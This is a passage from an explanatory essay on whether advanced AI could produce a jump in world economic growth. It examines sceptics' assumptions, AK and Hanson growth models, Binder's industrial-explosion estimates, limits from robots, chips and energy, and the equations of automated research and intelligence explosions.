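| 4.7 percent | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10 percent | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6 percent | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30 percent | 51 times | 2,600 times |

Doubling world output in 15 years takes only 4.7 percent growth a year. Raising it tenfold in that time takes 16.6 percent a year, and another 15 years at that pace would make output a hundred times today's. If growth stayed at its present 3 percent for the first five years, it would have to average 24 percent over the next ten to raise output tenfold.

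Growth of 10 percent can sound modest, so this arithmetic is useful for showing how large the claims are, but it doesn't show that they are false. World output rose sixteenfold in the twentieth century, and a rise that large within a century would have sounded absurd in 1700.

Moll and Imas then list five assumptions that they say must all hold for growth to reach double digits:

- AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
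- People continue to spend heavily on the things AI automates.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

The second would fail if spending moved to weak links, the tasks machines do badly. The fifth would fail if the difficulty of making discoveries grew faster than AI could add researchers.

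A list of five assumptions can make an outcome seem less likely than it is. If each assumption had an 80 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold about a third of the time. At 60 percent each, that falls to 8 percent. But the assumptions are not independent, since explosive progress in technology would also give people new things to buy and firms new reasons to invest. It's also doubtful that all five are necessary. Erdil and Besiroglu get growth above 30 percent from a model with no technological progress, provided that AI workers are cheap enough and society saves enough to keep building them.

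### How quickly firms and institutions can change

The speed of adoption may matter more than anything else on the list over 15 years. If the economy took ten years to adopt the technology, the fourfold rise in output from ten times as much labour would mean growth of about 18 percent a year, including ordinary growth. If adoption took 20 years, growth would be between 10 and 11 percent a year, and if it took 50, only 6 percent.

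AI would have to be adopted quickly to cause a jump soon. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), growth reaches 15 percent by 2030 only in the most extreme of three scenarios, in which AI already performs almost half of today's cognitive work by that year.

Many organisations have been much slower than this. Most companies in a survey cited in the Clark Center's *AI and Growth* were still experimenting with AI or running pilot projects, and about a third had begun to use it on a larger scale. Getting access to a good model is often easier than putting it to use. A hospital with an excellent diagnostic system, for example, still has to connect it to patient records, decide who is responsible for its mistakes and change how doctors work.

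If most organisations change this slowly, AI may affect growth much as earlier technologies did. Jones considers this possible over the next 25 to 30 years and calls it "business as usual" or, borrowing a phrase from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, a "normal technology". He expects the outcome to fall between that and a large acceleration.

A speaker in *AI in 2040*, a podcast from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, disputes that adoption is slow, saying that AI has so far spread extraordinarily fast and that the roadblocks people expected do not seem to exist in practice. The survey doesn't necessarily contradict this, because a worker can start using a chatbot in an afternoon while her employer takes years to reorganise around it. Adoption could also speed up. AI agents may be able to do some of the work of connecting systems and rewriting procedures, and new firms designed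 around AI would have no old procedures to change, though they would still have to win customers.

Fast adoption could produce a brief surge even if people still had to do some of the work. According to Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, automating many tasks in under ten years could temporarily push growth to explosive rates. Such a surge would refute Moll and Imas's forecast, but it wouldn't count as a growth jump because a jump has to last.

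### Who would buy the output?

The Bennett School of Public Policy points out that most economic studies of AI estimate how much it could increase productivity, but few examine what people would want the extra output for. Falling wages could further limit demand for that output, since workers are also customers.

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas imagines an island with 100 workers and 10 owners of capital, where everyone lives on fish and coconuts. Each owner eats ten fish and ten coconuts a day and wants no more. When machines take over the fishing, the workers move to harvesting coconuts, and they may even be better off because fish are now cheap. When machines harvest the coconuts too, the workers have no wages to spend. The machines could produce 10,000 fish and coconuts a day, but the owners want only 200, so most of the machines stand idle.

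In a numerical version, output starts at 100 and workers receive 60 percent of income. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, while owners spend 20 cents. Another 38 units of spending do not depend on income. AI then cuts workers' share of income to 5 percent and lowers prices by 30 percent. Because people already have most of what they want, the lower prices raise the spending that does not depend on income only from 38 to 40. Output falls to 52, even though the economy could produce far more than before.

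The result depends heavily on the assumption that people buy little more when prices fall. If the fixed part of spending doubled to about 77, output would stay at 100. The example also assumes that nobody invests what the owners save. When Imas adds investment to the example, he finds that it would have to rise from 15 percent of output to more than half to keep output at 100. He considers that unrealistic unless firms find many more profitable projects.

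Imas himself thinks advanced AI probably won't shrink the economy. Labour's share of income might have to fall very far before that happened, and people have always found new things to want, such as air conditioning and foreign travel. Governments could also give everyone a share of the income from capital through a public investment fund like Alaska's. He expects weak demand to hold growth towards the low end of current forecasts without reversing it. It is also somewhat reassuring that US output has kept rising while labour's share of it has fallen, although that fall was gradual and workers still receive about half of the total.

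### Who would pay for the machines?

Investment could also fall short because people save too little. Imas describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which automation lowers wages, so young workers save less and the stock of capital gradually shrinks. The first generation gains from automation because it already owns capital, but later generations end up poorer.

In *Saving for the Machines* (2026), Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, also finds that saving greatly affects growth. According to EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026), automation in his model leads to growth of either 11.7 or 2.2 percent a year, depending on how saving responds. The lower figure is below the world's present growth rate.

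Economists do not know whether AI would raise or lower saving. Erdil and Besiroglu note that it might raise saving by concentrating wealth among people who save a lot, or lower it because people who expect to be much richer soon would have less reason to save now. Too much saving would cause Imas's problem, and too little would cause the problem in Benzell's model. An economy is unlikely to have both problems at once, so a sceptic cannot simply add them together.

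### Damage from cyberattacks

Better AI could also help people attack the computer systems that a more automated economy would depend on. Jones lists cyberattacks among the possible catastrophic risks of powerful AI, and one of Moll and Imas's conditions for double-digit growth is that there are no cyberattacks.

Attacks slow growth only while the share of output lost to them keeps rising. If attacks cost the economy 5 percent of its output every year, output is 5 percent lower than it could have been, but it still grows at its old rate. Suppose the economy would grow by 12 percent a year without attacks. To hold growth to 10 percent for a decade, attackers would have to increase the share lost every year, until it reached about a sixth.

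A single catastrophic attack could do more harm than that in one year, for instance by shutting down payments or electricity for weeks. The recovery would look like very fast growth. Erdil and Besiroglu avoid counting such rebounds by comparing each year's output with the highest level in any earlier year. GDP can also understate the damage, because it does not subtract the value of ruined equipment but does include the new equipment firms buy to replace it.

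Fear of attacks might slow growth more than the attacks themselves. A bank or power company that doesn't trust AI agents with its systems will give them less to do, which would delay adoption even if no attack succeeded. But AI can also help defenders find and repair weaknesses. It's uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more, so this assumption is a reason to widen a forecast's margin of error more than to lower the forecast by a particular amount.

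### Could governments prevent it?

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections to explosive growth from AI and find none decisive. They list regulation first among the reasons nobody should be highly confident of such growth, followed by inputs that are hard to increase quickly (such as land and energy), doubts about how much superhuman abilities are worth, and the pace of automation. They think many of the other arguments are weak, often because their supporters give no numbers. They also doubt that a preference for human-made goods would block growth, since people who make this objection may not be imagining AI that can do what a person does.

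Governments could restrict the largest training runs, which need huge, conspicuous data centres. They could also require human supervision in courts and hospitals, or use copyright law to limit the data available for training. Erdil and Besiroglu think visible AI failures might frighten people into supporting such rules.

Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth, because the rules would have to hold across most of the world for decades. Countries that relaxed them could become far richer and gain a military advantage. Better algorithms and cheaper chips would also keep reducing the cost of training a given AI, which would make violations harder to detect. England banned the export of important industrial machines and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers took out machines, blueprints and workers between the 1780s and the 1840s. Erdil and Besiroglu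 expect controls on AI to resemble nuclear arms control, which has limited the spread of weapons without stopping it. They think the strict regulation of nuclear power is a worse comparison, since countries had much less to lose by accepting it.

A few permissive countries could be enough to cause a jump in world growth. Suppose countries with a quarter of world output allow full automation and grow by 30 percent a year, while the rest grow by 3 percent. World growth is nearly 10 percent at first and reaches 24 percent after ten years, because the fast-growing countries make up a rising share of world output. This assumes that they could get the materials, chips and customers they needed even if the other countries kept their restrictions.

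Rules for particular occupations are a more serious obstacle over 15 years. A country can require a human doctor to approve each prescription, for example, without any international agreement. Some forecasts leave such rules out. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* models AI's effect on growth and finds that growth may exceed 20 percent once AI automates 30 percent of tasks. *On Not Feeling the AGI* objects that the model ignores regulatory, legal and social frictions, which are among the most important things to understand if AI doesn't rapidly transform everything.

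### What past growth cannot show

The main reply to the argument from steady growth is that the technologies behind that growth never replaced labour in general. Tractors and computers took over particular tasks, and people moved to others. More machines still meant more work for people. The economist Anton Korinek told the podcast Clearer Thinking that labour has been the limiting factor since the Industrial Revolution, which is why businesses often say they could expand if they could find more people.

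Davidson argues that if AI could substitute for people, it would restore a feedback loop that ended when birth rates fell, in which extra output led to more workers and more ideas. Growth since 1900 cannot show how fast an economy with that loop would grow, because none of the leading economies had it in that period.

This is a strong argument against expecting 2 percent growth forever, but a weaker one for expecting a jump soon. An AI that can do only some human work leaves the economy short of people to do the rest, much as earlier machines did. Jones thinks the weak links will slow AI's effects, but that machines might take over nearly all of them over several decades. Annual growth might then exceed 5 percent, which is more than double the historical rate per person but far less than a growth jump.

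The two sides may also disagree about which history to start from. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), written by a sceptic, suggests that starting beliefs may divide them more than beliefs about AI do. Someone who starts from 150 years of steady growth will want very strong evidence that AI is different, while someone who starts from ten thousand years of acceleration may see those 150 years as a pause.

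Forecasts can also seem to conflict only because they cover different periods. Erdil and Besiroglu see about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of this century. Moll and Imas could accept that estimate without changing their own forecast, which covers the 15 years to 2041.

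## Could machines that build machines sustain much faster growth?

If machines could do nearly all the work people now do, they could also build more machines like themselves. Hanson thinks this alone would cause the next growth jump. The argument rests on a simple model in which the growth rate depends on the share of output society invests, how much its capital produces and how quickly that capital wears out.

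### From a shortage of workers to the AK model

A factory that makes machine tools, such as lathes and presses, can produce enough in about a month to equip a second factory. But the second factory would also need machinists, so investors build only as many factories as they expect to staff. Hanson argues in Overcoming Bias that growth today therefore has to come mainly from innovation.

If robots could replace the machinists, factories could make their own workers. Doubling every kind of capital, including robots and the computers that control them, would then double output. Economists call this the AK model and write it as Y = A × K. Y is output and K is capital, as before, but A is now the output each unit of capital produces in a year.

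Suppose output is A × K, where K is the capital stock and A is output per unit of capital. If society invests a share s of its output and a fraction d of its capital wears out each year, investment adds s × A × K to the capital stock and wear removes d × K. Capital therefore grows at the rate s × A − d, and output grows at the same rate. If capital is worth three years' output, A is one third.

| Share of output invested | Value of capital | Wears out each year | Growth |
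|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 years' output | 5% | 3% a year |
| 50% | 3 years' output | 5% | 12% a year |
| 50% | 1 year's output | 5% | 45% a year |
| 50% | 1 year's output | 20% | 30% a year |
| 50% | 3 weeks' output | 5% | Doubles every month |

The first row resembles the present world economy, so machine workers would hardly speed up growth if these three numbers stayed the same. For output to double every month, which Hanson thinks is plausible, capital would have to produce its own value about fifty times faster than it does now.

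### What full automation would change

Capital is worth about three years' output today partly because workers are scarce. Most factories, offices and vehicles stand idle at night and at weekends. A week has about four times as many hours as a normal working week. If robots supplied four times as much labour for the same buildings and equipment, output would rise to about 2.5 times its current level under the standard formula, which raises labour to the power of two thirds. Capital would then be worth 1.2 years' output, and an economy that invested half its output would grow by 37 percent a year.

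The mix of capital would also change. Houses, shops and hospitals make up much of today's stock, and they do little to produce more capital. An economy built for growth would have far more steelworks and machine shops.

Investment should also become more attractive. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), points out that people now consume about four fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Binder attributes this to the shortage of workers, since extra factories would have nobody to run them. If capital produced its own value every year, each $100 invested would earn about $95 a year after accounting for wear. Few investors could ignore that return, although saving might still fall for other reasons.

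Faster growth might lead firms to choose machines that wear out sooner. When output doubles every year, a cheap machine that lasts three years can be a better investment than an expensive one that lasts thirty, because the money saved can be used to build something else immediately. The faster wear would offset some of the gain from cheaper capital.

### Hanson's two models

Hanson once doubted that any single technology could make growth this fast. His paper *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998) treated growth as a market in which savers supply capital and investment projects use it. People save only if the return makes up for waiting, and they want a higher return when they expect to be richer later. Hanson also assumed that investors keep about half of what their projects yield and that the rest goes to others, such as competitors who copy them.

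His figures for 1995 were growth of 2 percent per person and a total return on investment of 10 percent, with 34 percent of the world's capital, including people's skills, devoted to making more capital. In his equations, growth of 37 percent per person would require a return of 80 percent, with 48 percent of capital devoted to making more. That share would have to rise by about two fifths, but returns would have to rise eightfold, even on the worst project still funded.

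That requires a technology that improves almost every kind of investment at once. He argued that nearly free electricity would not be enough, because most of the price of electricity pays for delivery. He thought all new technologies together might gradually produce fast growth in about a century and a half.

Machine labour could meet his condition, since almost every investment needs workers. Hanson modelled it in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, which later writers date to 2001. In this model, the growth rate of output is

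(a + α × n + γ × p) / (1 − β − γ)

where a is the growth rate of general technology, n that of the human population, and p the rate at which computers get cheaper. The other letters are the weights of labour (α), computers (γ) and other capital (β) in production.

He set technology growth at 1 percent, population growth at 1.5 percent and the weights at 0.25, 0.02 and 0.5, and assumed that the price of computers would halve every two years. Under these assumptions, output grows by 4.3 percent a year. Once computers are cheap enough to do human jobs, labour's weight moves to computers, raising theirs from 0.02 to 0.27. Growth rises to 45 percent a year, and output doubles every 18 months. If people still insisted on human workers for jobs with a weight of 0.05, output would double every 27 months.

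Nearly all of this acceleration comes from the falling price of computers. If their price stayed constant, the same formula would give 2.9 percent growth without machine workers and 4.3 percent with them. Hanson deliberately assumed strong diminishing returns, so that doubling all inputs raised output by only about 70 percent. The AK model does not need falling prices, but it assumes that doubling capital doubles output.

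### How much a fixed supply of land matters

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews many growth models of this kind. The 2025 revision concludes that automating production alone would greatly raise the growth rate under almost any standard assumptions. The effects of automating research alone are less certain. If the machines also improve, growth keeps accelerating, because a robot population that doubles one year might triple the next.

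They think full automation will probably become profitable eventually, even if machine workers remain expensive, because wages tend to rise. But this could take a long time. If a machine worker cost $1 million a year and replaced someone earning $50,000, wages would have to rise twentyfold, which would take about 150 years at 2 percent a year.

Land and other natural resources are the most obvious inputs that factories can't make. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income going to these resources below 5 percent and see no clear sign that it is rising. With a share of 5 percent and an elasticity of substitution of 1, doubling all other capital raises output by 93 percent rather than 100. After that capital has grown a thousandfold, each unit of it produces about 30 percent less than at first. An economy that started with 45 percent growth would take nearly two decades to reach that point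 and would still be growing by 30 percent a year.

Growth would eventually depend on new technology again, but would need much less of it. In the model, technical progress of 1 percent a year supports output growth of about 1.5 percent today and 20 percent after full automation. This result would change if other inputs were poor substitutes for land. Land's share of income would then rise as everything else became cheaper, until land alone limited growth.

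### Estimates from what industries buy

The AK model treats all capital as interchangeable, but a steelworks needs more than steel to expand. Binder's more technical posts use the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. He adds the equipment each industry owns, replaces its workers with robots and computers, and calculates how fast all the industries could grow together. He assumes that no technology improves after full automation.

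*The AI industrial explosion part 4* estimates that the steel industry could make enough steel to replace its own equipment in about 18 days, and that the machine tool industry could make enough tools to replace its own equipment in 29 days. These figures fit Hanson's claim that factories can double physical capital in weeks or months. But the whole economy would need about seven months to double, even if people consumed nothing, because each industry also has to supply all the others.

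That estimate assumes that firms have removed equipment and services that only human workers need. Earlier estimates in *The AI industrial explosion part 1* assume production methods much like those of 2017.

| Assumption about the automated economy | Time to double |
|---|---|
| All output reinvested, plants running nonstop | 9 months |
| All output reinvested, plants running at emergency rates | 1.2 years |
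| Half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| Saving set by a standard economic formula | 1.2 to 2.2 years |

These figures support explosive growth but not Hanson's monthly doubling. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* discusses several ways to speed up growth with existing methods, including using cheaper, short-lived equipment and more labour, which would be almost free.

The cost of machine workers has little effect on how fast the economy could grow. Binder assumes that a mass-produced robot body costs $30,000. If it works around the clock and replaces labour costing $30 an hour, it pays for itself in six weeks. Even if robots and computing cost ten times his central estimates and plants kept their present operating hours, the economy would double in just over two years.

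But the six-week figure shows only how profitable the first robots would be. As robots became plentiful, competition would push down the price of their work. An economy also needs mines, power stations and buildings, so it can't double every six weeks just because one kind of machine pays for itself that fast.

Binder measures physical output rather than GDP because prices would change too much for a simple conversion, so rapid growth in that measure may not mean a jump in economic growth. Trammell and Korinek describe a case where machines can make more machines without human help, but people still do much of the work of producing consumer goods and services. If capital had a weight of one third in that production and grew by 45 percent a year, consumption would grow by only 15 percent a year. Living standards could therefore grow by well below 30 percent a year even while factories multiplied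 very quickly.

### The first few years

Even if full automation arrived tomorrow, the economy would have too many shops and too few machine-tool plants to grow at its maximum rate. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* models how this mix would shift, industry by industry, without letting consumption fall. It uses energy output as a rough measure of the economy's size, since every industry needs energy and power stations take a lot of capital to build.

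If society invests half its output and new capital takes six months to come into use, energy output doubles in 4.3 years, growing about 17 percent a year. It then doubles again in another 2.3 years, growing about 35 percent a year. Explosive growth might therefore not begin until several years after machines could do all the work.

Most factories take one to two years to build, but Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could build a factory in three to six months. Permits could take longer than construction, but they would mostly delay growth rather than prevent it, unless governments kept refusing them.

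Slow adoption might also delay growth more than prevent it. *Taking AGI literally bananas* (2026) describes a case in which potential output doubles every year while actual output closes only 3.5 percent of the gap each year. Actual output eventually doubles every year too, but it stays at about a twentieth of potential output, or four to five years behind. But people have to build robots and factories out of actual output, so if they adopt machine labour slowly, potential output can't grow that fast either.

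### Robots in 2026

All these models assume machine workers that do not yet exist. In August 2026 Binder wrote that robots could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. The Chinese company Unitree was selling a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla was reportedly aiming to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. Binder thinks the main obstacle is control rather than machinery, because robot arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over fifty years, and people have long done skilled work with remote-controlled machines.

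*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production had been doubling every six months, but from almost nothing. Most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing because the machines could do little useful work. Robot arms do useful work in factories, and manufacturers made about 570,000 of them a year, but their production had been doubling only every eight years.

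Denain and Rivière then suppose that at the end of 2027 robots suddenly become so useful that demand for them is nearly unlimited. They think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and usually more than two years in the West. The scarcest parts would be precision gears called reducers, which turn a motor's fast spin into slower, stronger movement. In 2026 the world made enough reducers for about 500,000 humanoids.

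Ten million robots working around the clock could work as many hours as about 40 million people, or 1 percent of the world's workforce. Replacing most human labour would therefore take many years of rapid expansion. Binder replies that the industries needed for growth employ relatively few people, so robots could run those industries first. In his model, the number of robots reaches tens of millions within a few years and hundreds of millions by the eighth year.

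People would still build most of the early robots. According to *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026), robots could sustain their own numbers once they build new ones faster than old ones retire. If a robot lasts five years, every hundred robots must build more than twenty a year. Robots were not close to this rate in 2026, but robots that helped in only some stages of production could still make human workers much more productive.

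Robots may also remain far behind software. Walking and handling objects are easy for people but difficult for machines, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. In a numerical example, *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) has computers take over mental work after 11.5 years and physical work only after 92. It assumes that physical work needs ten million times as much computing and that the supply of computing grows by about 22 percent a year. The example mainly shows how sensitive such dates are to guesses about computing. If supply instead doubled every ten months, as the stock of Nvidia's AI chips has for six years, the 92 years would shrink to about 22.

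### Chip plants

Machine workers need chips to run their software. Trammell and Korinek calculate that, if software were as efficient as the brain, Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could support about 10 million virtual researchers. Matching the world's 3.6 billion workers would take eight or nine more doublings, or about seven years at the recent pace. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary by a factor of 10,000, so the date could easily be off by a decade.

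It is uncertain whether chip production can keep growing this fast. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* estimates that Nvidia would turn about $6 billion of spending on chip plants, spread over the plants' working lives, into $200 billion of revenue in 2025. The industry could therefore afford many more plants, but it can't immediately get the extremely complicated equipment they need, even if it can pay for it. Several readers of Binder's first post thought chip plants would be the main constraint on an automated economy.

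Binder doubts this, because chips are a small part of the capital such an economy needs. Investors could also make up for long construction times by starting more plants at once. He acknowledges he has not studied the question in detail. Chip plants seem more likely to limit the first few doublings than the growth rate after that, since robots could eventually help build the equipment too.

### Minerals, energy and waste heat

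Mining makes up only about 1 percent of US output, so minerals can become several times more expensive without slowing growth much. Copper is one of the harder cases. The average ore contained about 2 percent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 percent now. Binder estimates that an economy ten times larger would have to use ore with only 0.15 percent copper, and that each tonne of copper would then take about 3.3 times as much mining equipment as it does now.

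At concentrations below about 0.1 percent, most copper is locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it could take hundreds of times as much energy as extracting it from richer ores. Builders could use aluminium for most wiring instead. It conducts less well than copper, but it is lighter and very abundant in the Earth's crust.

Energy could slow growth considerably. Building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil reserves, and burning enough coal to replace that oil would be disastrous for the climate. If Binder's fastest-growing economy ran on present-day solar power instead of fossil fuels, its doubling time would rise from 7 months to about 17.

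Better designs might remove much of this delay. Solar farms usually last about 25 years, which requires glass, frames and other heavy parts. Binder describes a much lighter system that lasts only one year and could generate as much energy in about ten days as it took to build. Including factories and construction delays, he estimates that energy supply could double in ten days to a month. The design depends on solar materials that nobody has produced on a large scale, and he has not shown that robots and chips could multiply that fast.

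So energy does not rule out Hanson's monthly doubling, but it may limit how long such growth could last. By Binder's figures, covering all the world's land with solar panels would provide about 330 times as much energy as people use now. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach that limit in a little over eight years. If it grew by 30 percent a year, it would take about 22 years.

Nuclear fission, fusion and fossil fuels have a different limit, because nearly all the energy they release ends up as heat. A hundredfold increase in energy use from these sources would warm the Earth about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. If their use doubled every year, it would reach that point in less than seven years. Solar panels add less heat because most of the sunlight they use would have warmed the ground anyway.

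Output could outgrow energy use if people learned to produce more with each unit of energy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also suggests that solar farms in space could raise energy use more than a billionfold. But an economy that needed either of these to keep growing would again depend on new technology.

Hanson thinks the economy might double every month in the next growth mode, but for only a year or so before something else changed. Twelve doublings would make output about 4,100 times larger. Even with solar panels on all the world's land, that would require energy use per unit of output to fall by more than nine tenths.

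### Would this come before an intelligence explosion?

Binder's calculations support Hanson's view that machine workers could speed up growth without an intelligence explosion. With such workers, an economy could double every year or two without automated research or any other new technology.

Hanson expects machine workers to also come first, but this is less certain. According to Binder, by 2026 programmers at leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code and AI was producing original proofs of long-standing mathematical problems, while robots were still learning household chores.

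Faster research could also bring robot labour sooner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects AI to design robots and direct the human workers who build the first ones. An intelligence explosion could therefore help start the physical expansion, though the expansion could continue without one.

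## Could automated research sustain much faster growth?

Even an economy of machines that build machines would eventually need new technology to keep growing. New technology comes from research, which people still mostly do. The second argument for a growth jump is that AI could take over this work too. A richer economy can pay for more research, which makes it richer still, but the number of people able to do research has so far kept this loop weak. If computers could do the research, extra output could buy extra researchers as easily as it buys extra machines.

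Unlike a machine, an idea can be used by any number of people at once. A lathe serves one machinist at a time, but every lathe maker in the world can use a better lathe design. A good idea can therefore raise the output of all workers and machines together.

### An equation for new ideas

Charles Jones introduced the standard equation for this process in 1995. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write it as

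dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

where A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is research effort, such as the number of researchers. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, E^λ / A^β.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes the returns to adding researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. Economists usually expect λ to be below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 52 percent. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, each time technology doubles, the same researchers can achieve 24 percent less growth.

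With a fixed number of human researchers, growth therefore slows. It can hold steady only if research effort keeps growing, and technology then grows λ/β times as fast as research effort. With these exponents the ratio is 1.5, so if research effort grows by 2 percent a year, technology can grow by 3 percent a year.

AI changes what E depends on. Take research on AI itself, and let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it gets out of a given computer. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of computers, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers those computers can run. E is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes

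dA/dt = c × A^(1 + λ − β)

where c is a constant. The growth rate is now c × A^(λ − β). It rises as AI improves if λ is greater than β, stays constant if the two are equal, and falls if λ is smaller.

When λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 15 percent, so the next doubling takes 13 percent less time. If the two values are swapped, each doubling takes about 15 percent more time than the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

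| Doubling | Time it takes if λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | Time it takes if λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 year | 1 year |
| 6th | 6 months | 2 years |
| 11th | 3 months | 4 years |
| 21st | 3 weeks | 16 years |

Twenty doublings, or a millionfold improvement, take a little over 7 years in the first case and about 100 in the second. In the first case, all later doublings, however many, would fit into another six months. Like Roodman's curve, the equation reaches infinity at a definite date, so it must stop being valid before then. The second case still brings a thousandfold improvement in 20 years, so even a loop that slows down could change a great deal.

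The mathematician I. J. Good described the accelerating case in words in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities could design still better machines. He called the result an intelligence explosion.

### A century of progress in a decade

In 2018, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed that automated research could in theory make growth accelerate without limit. Much of the current debate goes back to Davidson's 2021 review of growth models, in which he asked how likely anything like this was in practice. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he tentatively put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30 percent if someone develops sufficiently advanced AI.

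William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse go further in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They think advanced AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. As an illustration, they imagine the last hundred years of discoveries squeezed into the ten years after 1925. In that timeline, the first Moon landing comes in mid-1929, and the Manhattan Project takes three months from launch to Hiroshima.

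Their argument compares the growth of human and AI research effort. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. In early 2025, the computing used in the largest AI training runs was growing about 4.5-fold a year. Better algorithms were cutting the computing needed for a given result about threefold a year, and improvements made after the main training run were adding roughly another threefold gain. Such growth has little effect on total research effort while AI's share is tiny, but that share can rise quickly. An AI workforce that supplied 0.1 percent of research effort and grew tenfold a year would match all human researchers after three years and do ten times as much as they do after four.

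How much progress the extra effort would produce is less certain. If λ is 0.6, making progress ten times faster takes about 46 times as much research effort at the start, and more as ideas get harder to find. At 2 percent growth a year, output per person rises about sevenfold in a century. Achieving the same rise in a decade would take growth of about 22 percent a year, somewhat short of explosive growth. Even that would require firms to put the new technology to use as fast as researchers produced it.

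### How long each round takes

The equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each small improvement in an AI immediately made it a better researcher. But a person or an AI has to design the next system, train it and put it to work. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time this takes the "generation time" and shows that much depends on it.

If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount, however large. AI might still improve faster than exponentially, but it could never reach infinity at a definite date. It could do that only if the generation time shrank towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985. If AI researchers doubled the speed of computers in two years, the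 faster machines would let them double it again in one year, then in six months, and so on, and after four years the speed would be infinite.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could shrink that far. The loops he considers range from replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips, which takes decades, to redesigning the software around a finished model, which takes seconds. The quickest loops change only a small part of the system, so they would probably run out of improvements soon if nothing else changed. Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, though developers can keep improving a model after its main training run.

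He therefore finds three phases plausible. Progress would speed up while AI took over from people and the generation time fell, then continue at a steady but much faster exponential rate, then level off as AI approached some limit. The first two phases look rather like one of Hanson's transitions between growth modes, but in AI instead of the economy.

Ord also points out that the usual equation describes the same AI running more cheaply, which makes it a model of an explosion in labour rather than intelligence. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates cheaper AI from more capable AI. Its model includes research tasks that only people can do, which limit total research capacity however cheap AI becomes. If AI can do 90 percent of tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, unlimited computing would raise research capacity to at most 100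 times what the human researchers could achieve alone. At 99 percent, the ceiling is 10,000 times. For progress to keep accelerating, doubling cumulative research effort must more than double both the supply of AI labour and this ceiling.

### From better software to a richer economy

An intelligence explosion in software could happen without a jump in economic growth, because ideas seem to get harder to find much faster in the economy as a whole than in AI. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues found in 2020 that American research effort had risen more than twentyfold since the 1930s, while productivity growth had not risen. Their figures imply a β of about 3 if λ is 1.

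With exponents like these, automated research would mostly raise the level of productivity rather than its long-run growth rate. A hundredfold increase in research effort would eventually make technology about 4.4 times as productive as it would otherwise be. After that, growth would again depend on how quickly research effort grew. This is one reason Trammell and Korinek doubt that automating research alone would transform growth.

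The result changes when several feedback loops reinforce one another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network in which research in one sector makes researchers in other sectors more productive. It also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the two together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

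Research on AI software and research on chips could together sustain accelerating progress even if neither could alone. For example, if doubling research effort yields only 0.7 of a doubling in software efficiency, software research cannot sustain its own acceleration. The same is true of chip research if doubling effort yields only 0.7 of a doubling in computing power. But the amount of AI labour depends on software efficiency multiplied by computing power. If AI does both kinds of research, doubling the effort on each produces 0.7 + 0.7, or 1.4, doublings of AI labour, and progress accelerates.

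Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, in which all software research and 5 percent of other research is automated. Growth in the simulation reaches infinity within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough. This condition is hard to meet in physical industries, because the model's chip research has to turn into actual chips, which requires factories that take years to build. Robots could speed up construction, and new designs could relieve the shortages that would otherwise eventually stop the robots from multiplying.

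### Thorstad's and Hanson's doubts

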